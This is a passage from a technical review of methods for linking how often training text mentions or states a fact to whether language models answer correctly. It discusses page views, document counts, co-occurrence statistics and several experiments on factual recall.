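To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to detect the facts in the models' internal representations. With one biography per person, the classifiers could identify the employer only at the word just before it. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, instead of to the person's name. With five reworded and reordered biographies, the classifiers could identify nearly all the facts before the text had stated any of them. In the single biographies, the birth date always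 came straight after the name, which fits this account because the model got 33% of birth dates right while doing poorly on the other facts.

When the researchers mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the pretraining text, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on the other half with only one biography each, so variety was not strictly necessary. Varying the biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, also raised accuracy for people with only one. How well a model answers questions about one person therefore depends partly on how the corpus describes others, which a count of that person's name does not measure.

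Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, used an even more artificial corpus to find out which differences between contexts matter. Each of their 100 "facts" was an arbitrary pair of tokens. They inserted the pairs into ten templates, each a random pattern of filler tokens with two slots for the pair. A fact appeared in one to nine templates, but its total frequency stayed about the same. They tested whether a small model could complete the pair in a template that had not contained that fact during training.

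The effect depended on how the templates differed. When the slots changed position between templates, models that saw each fact in only one or two templates made severe errors on new combinations, and with the least variety even long training did not help. A single template per fact was enough when the slots stayed in place and only the filler varied, though learning was slightly delayed. More variety also slowed learning. After about 3,000 training steps, an intermediate number of templates gave the best accuracy, and models trained on the most varied data caught up only with more training. A researcher who correlates document frequency with accuracy at an early checkpoint could therefore miss a benefit that appears later. The models had four layers, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to hold for full-sized language models.

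### Where document counts miss variety

The two experiments are good evidence that varied contexts help a model use a fact in new situations, but weaker evidence that document frequency is the way to measure variety. Five copies of one biography and five different biographies both give a document frequency of five. Removing exact copies solves that problem, but many corpus builders also remove near-copies. A filter for near-copies would probably treat the five reordered biographies as duplicates, even though reordering alone was enough to reach 70% accuracy.

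Automatically generated pages cause a similar error. A property website might publish thousands of pages that mention a town in an identical sentence, and each page adds one to the town's document frequency. A long encyclopedia adds only one, however many ways it discusses the town. Counting training sequences would help with the encyclopedia, and counting distinct websites or distinct surrounding sentences might help with the generated pages. Even then, Behnia and colleagues' results suggest that some differences between contexts matter far more than others.

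Counting the documents that mention a name includes pages that never state the fact in question, so studies of particular facts usually count the documents that contain both the subject and the object.

### Wikipedia page views and PopQA

Researchers who don't have the training text can't count the documents in it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a stand-in for how often the web discusses that subject. They did so mainly because linking names to entities across billions of tokens would have been expensive or inaccurate and because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, but also because page views fitted their intuition. *LMEnt* (2025) has since done such linking, tagging 400 million mentions in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens.

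PopQA is a set of about 14,000 questions about subjects from famous to obscure, based on Wikidata, an open database of facts. The original study tested ten models, all old by now. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, that version of GPT-3 got 19% right, only slightly more than the 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters. Larger models did better mostly on popular subjects.

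Mallen and colleagues wanted to predict from the question alone when a model should look something up in Wikipedia before answering. A system that looked things up only for less popular subjects improved performance on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Page views were useful for this because they predicted errors. They are much weaker evidence about what a model learned from its training text, since they record what people read rather than what they wrote. PopQA also includes relations, such as a person's nationality, for which a model can often guess the answer from the name.

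Page views are still used. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark for false answers, combines them with five other statistics to estimate how well known an entity is, on the grounds that well-known entities are more likely to appear in training data. Attempts to validate page views have produced quite different results. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models gave to the names. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put things in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) But a name's probability is an outcome measure, not a corpus statistic, and it also depends on how predictable the spelling is. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) instead compared page views with how often names appeared in the text of 200,000 Wikipedia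 articles, and found a rank correlation of only 0.35.

### Publications as a measure of topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They had no access to the training corpora, so they measured "topic frequency" by counting the works in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, whose title or abstract matched the topic. The counts ranged from 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million on climate change.

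For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted the curve

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic and σ is the logistic function. Model size explained 42% of the variance and topic frequency another 18%. With the fitted values of 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, ten times as many works on a topic went with the same improvement as roughly twice as many parameters.

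This *S* is a document frequency, but it counts works in an index of scholarship instead of documents in the training text. It also rises with the number of possible right answers, which is over a million works for climate change but only a few dozen for rural school dropout. Even if the training text mentioned every paper equally often, a model would probably score higher on climate change. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that *S* also reflects how many distinct facts a topic has, and that their framework doesn't formally separate this from how strongly the training text reinforces each fact.

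The citation analysis is more informative because it assigns a count to each paper. Among the references that models recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models seem to recall less famous papers as well. However, citation counts don't measure how often a training corpus mentions a paper, and papers on topics with many publications tend to be cited more.

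### Page views against 7.4 trillion tokens

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with counts of entity mentions in the full training text of the Olmo 3 base models, which is 7.4 trillion tokens including the two later stages of training. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, locations, organisations, art and products) from Wikidata and counted how often each entity's name and unambiguous aliases occur. They then kept only the 200 least-mentioned and 200 most-mentioned entities of each type, 2,000 in all. Because they counted mentions rather than documents, the study tests page views as a stand-in for term frequency, not breadth.

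For every pair of entities within a type, they also asked two Olmo models which was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. The table gives the average rank correlations with the number of mentions.

| Entities | Page views | Judgements of the 7B model | Judgements of the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| The 1,000 with the fewest mentions | 0.101 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
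| The 1,000 with the most mentions | 0.408 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude from the 0.755 that mentions in the training text are a meaningful proxy for real-world popularity, which they measure by page views. But the choice of entities makes a high figure almost inevitable. Suppose that every entity in the top group has more page views than every entity in the bottom group, and that within each group page views have no relationship at all to mentions. The rank correlation for the two groups together is then already 0.75. With some order inside the groups, it becomes approximately

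$$\rho_{\text{all}}\approx 0.75+0.25\times\frac{\rho_{\text{fewest}}+\rho_{\text{most}}}{2}$$

For people, the correlations within the two groups were 0.003 and 0.557, so the formula gives 0.82, which matches the reported figure. Page views must therefore separate the most-mentioned people from the least-mentioned almost perfectly, but they don't usefully rank the least-mentioned people. For products, the reported figure of 0.688 is well below the 0.83 that complete separation would give, so the two groups overlap.

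The correlations within the groups may mislead in the opposite direction, because entities in the same group have more similar numbers of mentions than a random sample would, and that tends to lower a correlation. The correlation across all 5,000 entities of each type would be the most useful figure. The researchers cut the sample because asking a model about every pair would have taken about 750 million prompts, but comparing page views with mentions requires no prompts. Until someone makes that comparison, page views look adequate for telling very common names from very rare ones and doubtful for ranking the obscure subjects that PopQA was meant to cover.

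The study's main claim is that the models' judgements of popularity follow mentions in the training text more closely than they follow page views. Testing this requires correlating the judgements with both mentions and page views, but Mozafari and colleagues report only the correlation with mentions. The page-view figures in their main table are also correlations with mentions. They show that the larger model's judgements match mentions slightly better (0.795) than page views do (0.755), but the judgements could match page views better still. For people, the figures are 0.837 and 0.820, which are compatible with any correlation between judgements and page views from 0.37 to almost 1.

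The results for rare entities give the claim some support. If the larger model's judgements simply reproduced the ranking by page views, their correlation with mentions in this group would be 0.101, the same as for page views, but it is 0.308. The judgements must therefore reflect something about the training text that page views don't, though overall they could still correlate more strongly with page views than with mentions. Mozafari and colleagues have released their processed data and code, so other researchers should be able to calculate the missing correlation between the judgements and page views.

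## Subject–object co-occurrence as a measure of how often a fact was stated

Researchers use co-occurrence counts to test whether a model learns a fact in proportion to how often its training text states it. For Dante's birthplace, the ideal statistic would be the number of times the text states the fact in any wording, such as "Dante was born in Florence" or "Florence, Dante's birthplace".

Counting the text units that contain both Dante and Florence gives only an estimate of this number, and its quality depends on two rates. Precision is the share of the counted units that do state the fact. Recall is the share of all units stating the fact that the count includes. Together they connect the count to the number that the hypothesis is about:

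$$\text{units that state the fact}=\text{co-occurrence count}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Suppose 6,000 documents contain both names, and 40% of them, or 2,400, state the fact. If those 2,400 are 80% of all the documents that state it, the true number is 3,000, and the co-occurrence count is twice that. An error like this is harmless if the factor is the same for every fact, because the facts keep the same ranking, but the ranking can change if the factor differs from one fact to another.

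### Distant supervision

Treating two names in the same sentence as a sign of a stated fact is older than large language models. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, wanted to extract facts from text without labeling sentences by hand. They took 1.8 million facts from Freebase, a public database, and searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both names in a fact. They then trained a classifier on the wording of those sentences, assuming that each one might express the relation. They called the method distant supervision because the labels came from a database.

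They expected many of the sentences to be misleading. For the relation between a place and the larger area that contains it, a sentence calling Richmond the capital of Virginia is a useful example. A sentence about the Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France also contains a valid pair, but it doesn't state that Nantes is in France. The classifier could handle such sentences because it combined evidence from many sentences and could give little weight to unhelpful wording. It extracted 10,000 facts, about two thirds of them correct.

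A co-occurrence count includes every sentence that names both the subject and the object, whatever its wording. The assumption that these sentences state the fact may not be accurate enough for counting, even though it is good enough for training a classifier.

In *T-REx*, Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) measured how often text that mentions a fact's subject and object also states the fact. They matched facts from Wikidata with the opening sections of about 3 million Wikipedia articles. One of their methods links every pair of entities in a sentence to whatever relation Wikidata records between them, and counts pronouns that refer to the article's subject as mentions of it. Crowdworkers read a sample of the openings and judged whether the text explicitly stated each fact. It did for 88% of the pairs from this method, but the rate varied greatly between relations.

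| Relation | Pairs for which the text stated the fact |
|---|---|
| Located in | 94.9% |
| Country of citizenship | 91% |
| Educated at | 87.5% |
| Spouse | 75% |
| Capital | 40% |
| Shares border with | 14% |

Capital cities are the standard example in this field, and they have one of the lowest rates. A sentence from Elsahar and colleagues suggests why. "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" names a capital and its country, but only to say where Swift was born.

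The rates for individual relations may be imprecise, because the whole sample was 2,600 pairs divided among three matching methods. A bigger concern is that the opening of a Wikipedia article is unusually full of plainly stated facts. The text is more likely to state a fact connecting two names when they share a sentence there than when they appear in different posts of a forum thread.

### Choosing the names, the unit and the scale

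Adding aliases to a search, such as "Dante" for Dante Alighieri, can make a count less accurate. In tests of search methods for *LMEnt*, a search that ignored capital letters and accepted every alias had precision as low as 27%, because a word like "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. Entity-linking programs avoid many of these errors by using the surrounding words to decide which database entry a name refers to. They can count "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" together and leave out other Dantes.

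The next choice is the unit of text. The table shows five invented texts, with any longer than 2,048 tokens split into training sequences of that length.

| Text | Documents with both names | Training sequences with both | Sentences with both | Sentences that state the birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry: "Dante was born in Florence." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| School handout: "Dante was a poet. He was born in Florence." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
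| Travel page: "Florence has a museum devoted to Dante." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| History of literature, with the names in different chapters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biography of Dante, 20 sequences long | 1 | 15 | 60 | 2 |
| **Total** | **5** | **18** | **62** | **4** |

The document count comes closest to the four real statements, but partly by luck. It includes two texts that never give the birthplace, and it counts the biography only once, although it states the birthplace twice. The biography accounts for 60 of the 62 sentences in the sentence count, and most of those are presumably about Florentine politics. The sentence count also leaves out the handout, which uses a pronoun instead of a name. A five-word window would include the encyclopedia entry and exclude the travel page, where the names are further apart.

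Each unit also suits a different version of the hypothesis. Counting documents suits the claim that a model learns from the number of separate texts that connect Dante with Florence, and that repetition within a text makes no difference. Counting training sequences suits the claim that a model can connect two names only when it processes them together, and that every such occasion helps. Counting sentences or short windows suits the claim that the names have to be close together. A researcher who switches from documents to sentences to get a cleaner count therefore also changes the claim being tested.

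Developers often join documents end to end before cutting them into training sequences, so a sequence can mention Dante in text from one page and Florence in text from an unrelated one. *LMEnt* avoids this by never putting two documents in the same sequence.

Co-occurrence counts can run from one document to hundreds of thousands, and ten more documents presumably matter more for a fact that has five than for one that has 50,000. Researchers therefore take logarithms of the counts or sort the facts into bins such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. Zero has no logarithm, but adding one to every count keeps the facts whose subject and object never appear together. Dropping those facts would remove the cases where the hypothesis most clearly predicts that the model won't know the fact.

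### Relevant documents and trivia questions

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used this approach on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, including the Pile and the English part of ROOTS, the corpus used to train the BLOOM models. This took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each entity, the linker produced a list of the documents that mention it. The count for a subject–object pair is the number of documents that appear on both entities' lists.

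The facts came from two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, which they called relevant documents. If the accepted answers included several entities, they used the most common one. If the question contained several entities, they used the one that appeared with the answer in the most documents. They discarded questions with no relevant documents because they thought an entity-linking error had probably caused the zero count.

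The rule for choosing the question's entity raises the counts. One TriviaQA question asks which New York building a particular architect designed, and the answer is the Chrysler Building. If the linker recognises "New York", the rule will probably choose the city over the architect, because more pages probably mention the building with the city than with the architect.

The researchers put four solved examples in each prompt and accepted only exact matches with a listed answer. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) rose from 25% to over 55% as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000. The smaller BLOOM models showed the same trend, as did the GPT-Neo family, tested at sizes from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. Results on Natural Questions were similar. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest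 BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

These figures fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, that a model is more likely to know a fact if its training text states the fact more often. They don't support the literal version, because accuracy is nowhere near proportional to the count. Accuracy slightly more than doubled when the number of documents increased a thousandfold, a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

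Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether the documents they had counted as relevant really were. They sampled 300 TriviaQA questions, picked one document at random for each and read it. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful but not enough, and 40% contained nothing relevant. They describe this as a precision of about 60%, but 33% is the better figure for a hypothesis about text that states the fact. The drop from 88% in T-REx is not surprising, because two names are more likely to appear without any connection in a whole document than in a sentence, and a trivia question often combines several facts.

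The choice of corpus made little difference to the ranking of the TriviaQA questions. Counts in ROOTS, the Pile, C4 and OpenWebText had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with one another and 0.87 to 0.91 with counts in Wikipedia. This partly justifies the researchers' use of scaled-up OpenWebText counts for GPT-3, whose training text is not public. The correlations may be too high, however, because the same linker processed all the corpora, and a name it regularly misidentifies would have the wrong count in all of them. As with page views, a high correlation over a wide range of counts may also hide disagreement about facts with similar counts.

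For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the researchers plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions against the logarithm of model size. The points lay almost on a straight line, and extending it suggested that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. That is more than five million times the size of the largest model tested, so the figure is best read as a sign of how slowly accuracy on rare facts rose with size within the BLOOM family. Four years later, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent, although larger models have improved average performance.

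### Which rival explanations the controls remove

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents only because models do better with famous names. They counted the documents that mention the question's entity, with or without the answer, and did the same for the answer's entity. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Fame doesn't seem to help much when documents rarely mention both entities.

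This control is weaker than it looks, because models do badly on questions with so few relevant documents, which leaves little variation in accuracy for any statistic to explain. A better comparison would use questions whose names are equally common but appear together in very different numbers of documents. If accuracy still rose with the joint count, how common the names are could not explain the increase.

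Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether questions about rarely mentioned facts are harder in themselves. They took Natural Questions that five people had answered and marked one person's answers against those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers suggest that questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler and that the Wikipedia articles on those subjects are shorter.

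The people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, though, so the comparison only shows that the questions weren't harder to understand or to answer from a text. The answers could still be harder to recall, perhaps because they are long or unusual names. In a further experiment, presented as a way to improve the models, the researchers gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word passage around the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and the models then showed the same pattern as the people. The models could evidently understand the questions and write the answers, at least when they could copy them, but lacked the information.

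The most direct test was to change the training text. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each bin, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, with little difference between them.

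The questions were the same for both models, so differences in difficulty, or in how easy an answer is to guess, can't explain the drop. That makes this stronger evidence than any of the correlations. Two other explanations remain possible:

- The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers say they accounted for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but those questions would suffer from the shorter training too. Comparing them with equally common questions whose documents stayed in the corpus would have separated the two effects.
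- Deleting a document removes everything in it, including separate information about each name. The model may have lost general familiarity with Dante and with Florence as well as the statements that connect them.

The first explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the drop, since the overall decline was slight. The second is harder to dismiss. The experiment shows that documents with both names help a model answer the question, but 40% of the documents in the hand check were unrelated to it, and the deletions removed such documents too.

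### Counting too much and counting too little

When many of the counted documents don't state the fact, the usual risk is false support for the claim that the model learned from statements of it. Suppose those statements had no special effect, and the model only learned to produce names that often appear near each other. Accuracy would still rise with the co-occurrence count, and a researcher who treated the count as the number of statements would wrongly conclude that the model had learned from them.

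When the count misses text that states the fact, the usual danger is rejecting a true hypothesis. Elsahar and colleagues give the example of a short text that names David Bowie in one sentence and gives his birthplace in the next, referring to him only as "he". They note that text usually names its subject once, at the start of a paragraph, and then switches to pronouns. A count of sentences that contain both names could therefore be close to zero for a fact that the corpus states many times. If the model knew that fact, repetition would seem not to matter.

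Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Counting by document would include the passage about Bowie, but also long texts in which the names have no connection. Elsahar and colleagues took the opposite approach and required the sentence to name the relation too, with a term such as "capital". This raised overall accuracy from 88% to 95.7%, and to 100% for both capitals and borders, but the number of matches fell from 11.1 million to 1.2 million. By these figures, the stricter rule kept only about 12% of the correct matches, because most sentences that state a fact don't use the database's term for the relation.

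Overcounting can also produce false evidence against the effect of repetition when a study compares relations. Suppose 1,000 sentences each contain a place and the area it is located in, and another 1,000 each contain two neighbouring countries. At the rates in T-REx, about 949 of the first set would state the location and about 140 of the second would state the border. If a model knew fewer borders than locations, it would seem to be an exception to the effect of repetition because the co-occurrence counts are equal, although it had read only about a seventh as many statements of borders as of locations.

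The best protection is to read a sample of the counted text for each relation and each range of counts, since an average over all facts hides these differences. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 for most of this reading in *Rewriting History*. They found that between 9.8% and 61.3% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the questions and the search method. Kandpal and colleagues measured only precision. Recall is harder to check because the sample doesn't include the statements that the count missed. One could check it by reading a set of complete pages about a subject, marking every statement of the fact, and seeing how many the count includes.

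Researchers can also recover some of the missing statements automatically. *LMEnt* includes a program that identifies what pronouns and phrases such as "the team" refer to. Models may learn less from these indirect mentions than from names. Among frequently stated facts, the ones *LMEnt*'s largest model got right had slightly more training text that named both entities. If models do learn less from indirect mentions, a count that misses pronouns is less misleading than the number of missing statements suggests.

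A model could also infer a fact from separate documents. If one page says that Bowie was born in Brixton and another says that Brixton is in London, a model could work out that he was born in London even if no document mentions Bowie and London together. Whether the co-occurrence count of zero is then an error depends on the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is that a model knows only what its training text states outright, the zero is not an error, and a correct answer from the model would be evidence against the hypothesis. The zero is an error if the hypothesis is only that the information has to be somewhere in the text, because the two pages together contain it.

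### Facts stated in other languages

A count in one language misses statements of the fact in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through its training and found that whether the model could recall a fact depended mainly on how often the fact occurred, whatever the language. But the model also recalled some facts that were rare in a non-English language. The researchers attribute this mainly to transfer from English, especially for relations that involve named entities. That may be because many names look similar in different languages.

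Suppose a model correctly answers a question in Catalan about a fact that appears twice in Catalan text and 5,000 times in English text. Someone who counted only the Catalan text would conclude that the model had learned the fact from only two mentions. Adding the two counts could instead overstate how much text the model learned the fact from, because only some facts transfer between languages. It would be safer to treat the counts as separate predictors, as Chan and colleagues did with frequency and area, and use the data to estimate how much each one matters.

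The BLOOM results of Kandpal and colleagues may have the same problem, because BLOOM is multilingual and they counted only the English part of its corpus. Their counts could be nearly right for an American politician but far too low for a French village that English pages hardly mention.

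## When co-occurrence measures association and not the relation

Even an exact co-occurrence count can't show whether a model learned how two names are related or only that they often appear together. Suppose that thousands of documents contain both "France" and "Paris", and that a model correctly names Paris as the capital of France. The model may have learned the fact from text that states it, or it may have learned only that "Paris" often appears near "France". In the second case, it would probably answer "Paris" to any question about a French city. The count can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't record the relation between the names.

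### Questions that separate the two hypotheses

When the correct answer shares more documents with the subject than any other candidate does, both hypotheses predict that the model will get the question right, so even thousands more questions of this kind would not help decide between them. The hypotheses make different predictions when a wrong candidate shares the most documents with the subject. This is likely for countries whose largest city is not the capital, such as Canada. The document counts in the table are invented.

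| Question | Documents with both names | Answer if the model learned the fact | Answer if it repeats the most frequent companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris 6,000, Rome 400 | Paris | Paris |
| Capital of Canada | Toronto 2,500, Ottawa 900 | Ottawa | Toronto |
| Largest city in Canada | Toronto 2,500, Ottawa 900 | Toronto | Toronto |

A model that names Ottawa as Canada's capital can't simply be repeating Toronto, the city that appears most often with "Canada". A model that names Toronto may be doing so, although it could also have learned the mistake from text that contains it. Asking for both the capital and the largest city is better than asking for one, because a model that ignores the relation gives the same answer twice and gets exactly one right.

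This test does not rule out a subtler version of the companion hypothesis. Documents that contain both "Canada" and "capital" may mention Ottawa more often than Toronto. A model could then answer both questions correctly by choosing the name that appears most often with all the words in the question, without learning what a capital is. To rule this out, a researcher needs questions that use the fact in a way the training text did not.

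### Frequent companions among the wrong answers

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) tested whether GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models favor words that frequently co-occur with a fact's subject. They turned T-REx facts covering 41 relations into unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is". For each candidate answer, they then counted the Pile documents that contain both it and the subject.

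They also tried answering the questions without a language model, by always choosing the candidate with the highest co-occurrence count. When they limited the candidates to objects that the dataset lists for the relation, this rule was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. On the questions the rule gets right, both hypotheses predict the correct answer, so GPT-J's success there is no evidence that it learned more than which words occur together. But limiting the candidates helps the rule a lot, because it removes words that often occur with the subject but are the wrong kind of answer, such as neighbouring countries in a question about capitals.

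GPT-J's mistakes are more informative. It gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which shares 5,167 documents with Google and 1,744 with Nokia, the correct answer. It gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, with 246 shared documents, instead of Detroit, with 19. (Some of the 246 may be about other Tim Mitchells.)

In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. If the model always gave the subject's most frequent companion, the share would be 100%, so the extreme form of the companion hypothesis is false. The share was much higher than 38% for facts whose correct answer rarely appears with the subject.

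| Average share of the subject's documents that contain the correct answer | Failures in which the wrong answer had a higher count |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 72% | 15% |
| 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 56% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% |

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because no candidate can have a higher count than one that appears in all of the subject's documents, while many can have a higher count than one that appears in 1% of them. A useful comparison would be how often a randomly chosen wrong candidate has a higher count than the correct answer. Even so, the preference seems real. In the group where the correct answer appeared in about 1% of the subject's documents, the wrong answers GPT-J gave appeared in 26% on average, and random errors seem unlikely to produce a figure that high.

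Fine-tuning didn't remove the correlation between accuracy and co-occurrence. Kang and Choi fine-tuned the models on 70% of the facts, and all but the smallest model learned most of them. The facts the models failed to learn tended to be ones whose names rarely appear together in the Pile. Leaving out the half of the training facts whose names co-occur most strongly helped GPT-J learn the rare facts that remained, but made almost no difference to rare facts outside the training set. The correlation also held for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the Pile was only a stand-in for their training text.

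All of these results are correlations. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the causal effect of co-occurrence counts without the expense of retraining a model. They set out their assumptions about how training data influences a prediction, then applied them to existing models and text. They concluded that the counts do influence which answers a model gives, and that such models rely partly on shallow heuristics. The estimate depends on those assumptions, and it will be wrong if they left out something that affects both the count and the prediction, such as how easy a name is to guess.

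### Two ways to write the same fact

In Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, the researchers controlled the text that taught a model each fact. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital city, and gave each city an animal that it is famous for. Andoria has the capital Copperton, for example, and Copperton is famous for its lion. No pretrained model could already know these facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a Gemma model with 7 billion, on one of two kinds of text:

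- "Narrative" text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings.
- "Referencing" text stated it through a temporary clue. In an example with real names, a passage gives London, Paris and Rome a colour each and adds that the capital of France is the green one. The reader has to notice which city is green.

Within that passage, France appears with London and Rome as often as with Paris, so the companions alone don't identify the capital.

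To find out what the models had learned, Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of different continuations. For subject *s*, relation *r*, correct object *o* and a random wrong object *o′* of the same type, they calculated

$$\text{comparison ratio}=\frac{p(o\mid s,r)}{p(o'\mid s,r)},\qquad \text{negation ratio}=\frac{p(o\mid s,r)}{p(o\mid s,\text{not }r)}$$

The comparison ratio is high if the model gives Paris a much higher probability than London after "The capital city of France is". The negation ratio is high if the model gives Paris a much higher probability after that prompt than after "The capital city of France is not". A model that has only associated Paris with "France" and "capital" should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1, because both words are still in the prompt when "not" is added.

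The models trained on narrative text behaved in this way. After that training, the smaller Llama model had a log comparison ratio of 13.6 and a log negation ratio of 0.003, which means the negation ratio itself was almost exactly 1. After training on referencing text, the log ratios were 2.1 and 3.4, respectively. A log negation ratio near zero doesn't prove on its own that the model failed to learn the fact, since a model could know the capital and still handle "not" badly.

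The researchers therefore also asked questions that use the facts in other ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included five solved examples.

| Question | Llama 3 8B, narrative | Llama 3 8B, referencing | Llama 3 70B, narrative | Llama 3 70B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| The same, with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 | 42.5 | 100 |
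| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 36.2 | 95.0 |
| Which of two cities' famous animals is faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 61.0 | 94.0 |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 35.0 | 91.2 |

Both kinds of text seemed to teach the facts equally well on the simplest question, but the other questions showed a large difference. After narrative training, the bigger model did no better than the smaller one. Narrative text still taught the models something usable, since the smaller model got 58.2% of the four-option questions right, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

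Zhang and colleagues also found differences in where the models stored the two kinds of knowledge. They reset groups of layers to their values from before fine-tuning and measured which resets made the models fail. After narrative training, the simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while the multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. When they reset the upper two thirds of the 8-billion-parameter model after narrative training and trained it again on the same text, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. A co-occurrence count could not explain this improvement, because the count was the same in both rounds.

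Training on referencing text also worked better for real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combine several facts, the smaller Llama model got 27.4% right before fine-tuning, 61.3% after training on direct statements, and 74.6% after training on referencing text.

The title's claim that co-occurrence is not factual association seems right, but the experiment doesn't quite isolate co-occurrence as the cause. Every referencing passage about a country includes the correct city along with randomly chosen wrong ones. If each passage draws two wrong cities at random from the other 19, each wrong city appears in only about a tenth of that country's passages. A count over the whole corpus would then still rank the correct city first, as it would for the narrative text. The experiment is therefore a particularly clear warning about the count, which would show the same pattern for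 two corpora that taught the models very different things.

Referencing text also gives the model practice at finding an answer through an intermediate step, which questions about the animal of a country's capital require. Some of the improvement could come from that practice rather than from weaker word associations. Zhang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on these two styles of text. Pretraining data describes well-known facts in many styles, so direct statements may help more in pretraining than they did in this study.

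### Two-step questions without a shortcut

A model may be able to answer a question that combines two facts by association, skipping the intermediate step. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "the United States" because that name often appears with hers, without recalling that she was born in 1984.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to rule out this shortcut. They searched large text collections for documents that contain both the subject of a question and its final answer, and excluded any question for which they found one. They allowed documents that link the subject to the intermediate answer, or the intermediate answer to the final one, because the model needs to learn those two facts from somewhere. They also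 removed questions that a model could easily guess.

They then measured how often a model that could recall two facts separately could also combine them without writing out the steps. The best models managed this about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. The 80% is good evidence that a model can reach an answer that did not appear beside the subject in training. The gap between the two rates shows how misleading an average over all kinds of questions would be.

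A co-occurrence count is well suited to ruling out an explanation, which is how Yang and colleagues used it. The count only has to be zero, so it doesn't matter what relation the missing documents would have expressed. The weak point is the search, which can miss aliases and can't cover training text that a developer keeps private.

### Direction

A document that contains Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, adds one to the count for the pair whichever name comes first:

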